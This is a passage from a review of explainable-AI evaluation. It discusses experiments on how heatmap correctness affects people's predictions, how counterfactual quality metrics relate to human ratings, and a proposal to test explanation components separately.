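Comparing whole methods can't show how fidelity affects people, because the methods differ in many other ways. Kares and colleagues showed Grad-CAM's colours on top of the photograph, LIME's regions with the photograph faintly visible, and guided backpropagation's edges on their own. All participants could see the original image just above the explanation, but those with Grad-CAM didn't have to combine the two mentally. Grad-CAM's advantage could come from this display, from its compact regions or from what it reveals about the model. Differences in fidelity between existing methods may also be too small to affect anyone. To isolate fidelity, an experiment has to vary how correct the explanations are while keeping their appearance the same.

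In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, published in March 2026, Baer and colleagues did this with 200 participants and artificial data. Each stimulus was a randomly wandering curve of 200 points, with a 30-point-wide peak added somewhere along it for class A or a valley for class B. The random part produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not see which one determined the class. A heatmap marked the part of the curve that did. It marked peaks and valleys in the same way, so the marking itself did not reveal the class.

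To make an explanation less correct, the program shifted the marked region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the peak or valley. The heatmaps kept the same colours, smoothness and noise. Each participant saw one level of correctness throughout. They predicted the class of 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each one, then predicted 20 more without feedback, with guessing expected to give 50% accuracy.

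| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who could name the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People predicted the AI's decisions less accurately with heatmaps that were only partly correct. Compared with fully correct heatmaps, accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower when heatmaps were 70% correct and 16.5 points lower when they were 55% correct. The result for 85% correct heatmaps was inconclusive, with an estimated loss of 6.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues detected no loss between 70% and 55%, and they could rule out a loss of 10 points or more, which is two extra errors in 20 predictions.

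They interpret this pattern as a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make no difference. The flat part of the curve is weak evidence for that, because at 70% people were already within five points of guessing and could not do much worse. An easier task might have shown a further decline. The 8.1-point fall between 85% and 70% was significant, however.

The averages also don't show that participants split into two groups. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. When heatmap correctness was 70% or 55%, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Of the 23 successful participants, only 12 could name the pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two reported none.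 These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without being able to say how, since an abstract curve is hard to put into words.

People's impressions of their own understanding were unreliable. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI works, although the group barely did better than chance. In the 100% group, 59% agreed. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with actual performance (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly negligibly otherwise.

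The controls that make this experiment convincing also limit how far its results apply. There was no real model, and the supposed AI always followed the true rule, so a heatmap that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. Real explanation methods make errors other than the sideways shifts tested here, such as scattered noise or a constant bias towards edges. Every participant saw a heatmap, so it is unclear whether the bad ones were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place. Nobody knows where existing methods would fall on the experiment's overlap scale, because a deletion score can't be converted into a percentage of overlap.

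### Metrics and ratings of counterfactuals

Also in March 2026, Liedeker and colleagues compared seven metrics for counterfactuals with people's opinions. They generated counterfactuals for models that predict whether a mushroom is edible, how overweight a person is and whether a patient has heart disease, and selected 85 that differed widely in their scores. Each of 167 participants rated 12, giving about 24 sets of ratings per counterfactual. Participants judged whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Their answers to these questions were so closely related that the researchers also averaged them into one quality score.

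Five of the metrics were sparsity, proximity, closeness to the data, diversity and the oracle score. The other two were a trust score and completeness. The trust score checks whether the counterfactual lies nearer to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. Completeness here means the share of the five most important features' SHAP values that comes from features the counterfactual changes.

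Over all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a significant correlation with the quality score, at 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The others were all below 0.1 in size. The results for single datasets were quite different:

- For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity had negative correlations with several ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64.
- For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness had positive ones, from 0.37 to 0.52.
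- For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

Diversity was therefore correlated with people's answers in opposite directions for mushrooms and obesity, and pooling the data hid both correlations. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity. The direction of these preferences is uncertain, because the answers ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no". The reported averages use that scale, and if the correlations do too, the preferences are reversed, though they still differ between the datasets.

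Combining metrics did not reliably improve predictions of people's ratings. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of statistical model. On counterfactuals held back for testing, even the best kind of model did worse on average than always guessing the mean rating. In their detailed example, which predicts satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, the best combination used three metrics and explained 33% of the variation. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse. The 33% is also an overestimate, because picking the best of 127 combinations partly selects for luck.

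The study could reliably detect only large effects. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 or more. When all seven metrics were combined, it had the same chance only if they explained at least 40% of the variation. Detecting 15% would have required about 89 counterfactuals per dataset. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a useful proxy would produce a large effect, and that correlations below 0.3 have little practical value. This is reasonable, but it doesn't address correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, which the study could have missed.

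The similarity of the counterfactuals and disagreement among raters probably also lowered the correlations. All 85 counterfactuals were valid and came from one method, and their average quality scores had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on the four-point scale. The study therefore didn't test whether people object to counterfactuals that don't work. Individual raters agreed poorly with one another, which limits how well any metric could match their average.

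### Failed proxies or the wrong test

Kares and colleagues and Liedeker and colleagues both conclude that the metrics they tested fail as proxies for human outcomes. None of the studies here found a metric that closely tracked a human outcome across tasks.

The other conclusion is that fidelity is not meant to predict approval, because people can't see whether an explanation is true to the model. Schuff and colleagues point out that if someone replaces the model with one that works differently, the explanation stays just as convincing but is no longer faithful. A fidelity metric that agreed closely with people's ratings would therefore be suspect.

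This defence works for satisfaction and trust, but not for every metric or outcome. Sparsity and proximity describe things that people can see. If ratings rise with sparsity in one domain and fall with it in another, that is evidence against using sparsity as a general measure of quality. Most of the metrics in Liedeker and colleagues' study also describe visible properties, so the results provide little evidence about fidelity.

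The defence also doesn't apply to prediction. An accurate explanation of a model should help people predict its behaviour, but Colin and colleagues found no sign that methods with better deletion scores helped more. That could be because the deletion score is a poor measure of fidelity, the heatmaps differed in other ways, or fidelity doesn't matter to users. Baer and colleagues' experiment makes the last explanation unlikely, at least for large differences in fidelity. It is still unknown whether improving a fidelity score by a few percent helps anyone.

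Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, argue that much of the confusion comes from testing explanation systems as a single unit. They separate whether the information is technically correct from whether it is delivered effectively. A correct explanation is useless if nobody understands it, while an effective but incorrect one is dangerous because it persuades people of something false. A user study of the whole system may not reveal which part succeeded or failed, and an appealing display can produce a good result even when the explanation is incorrect.

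Their remedy is to test explanations the way programmers test software, first each component alone, then the components in combination, and finally the finished product. Computed metrics would test the algorithm that extracts the information, and studies with people would test the display and the way users interact with it. A new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation, such as counterfactuals, would then need only computed tests, including tests of properties that matter to users.

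That last step is questionable because it relies on knowing which computed properties matter to users, and Liedeker and colleagues found that these differed between the mushroom and obesity settings. Sokol and Vogt themselves stress that results from user studies often don't carry over to a new setting, which is a reason to repeat the studies when the setting changes, even if the type of explanation is familiar.

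Separating the components still helps diagnose problems. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 28 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps got less than 80% of their predictions right. Since those heatmaps marked the right place by design, the errors must have come from the format, the difficulty of the task or the participants' effort. When asked what the AI looked for, six of the 51 described only the coloured regions and not the curve underneath. Clearer instructions might have helped these six in a way that a better attribution algorithm would not.
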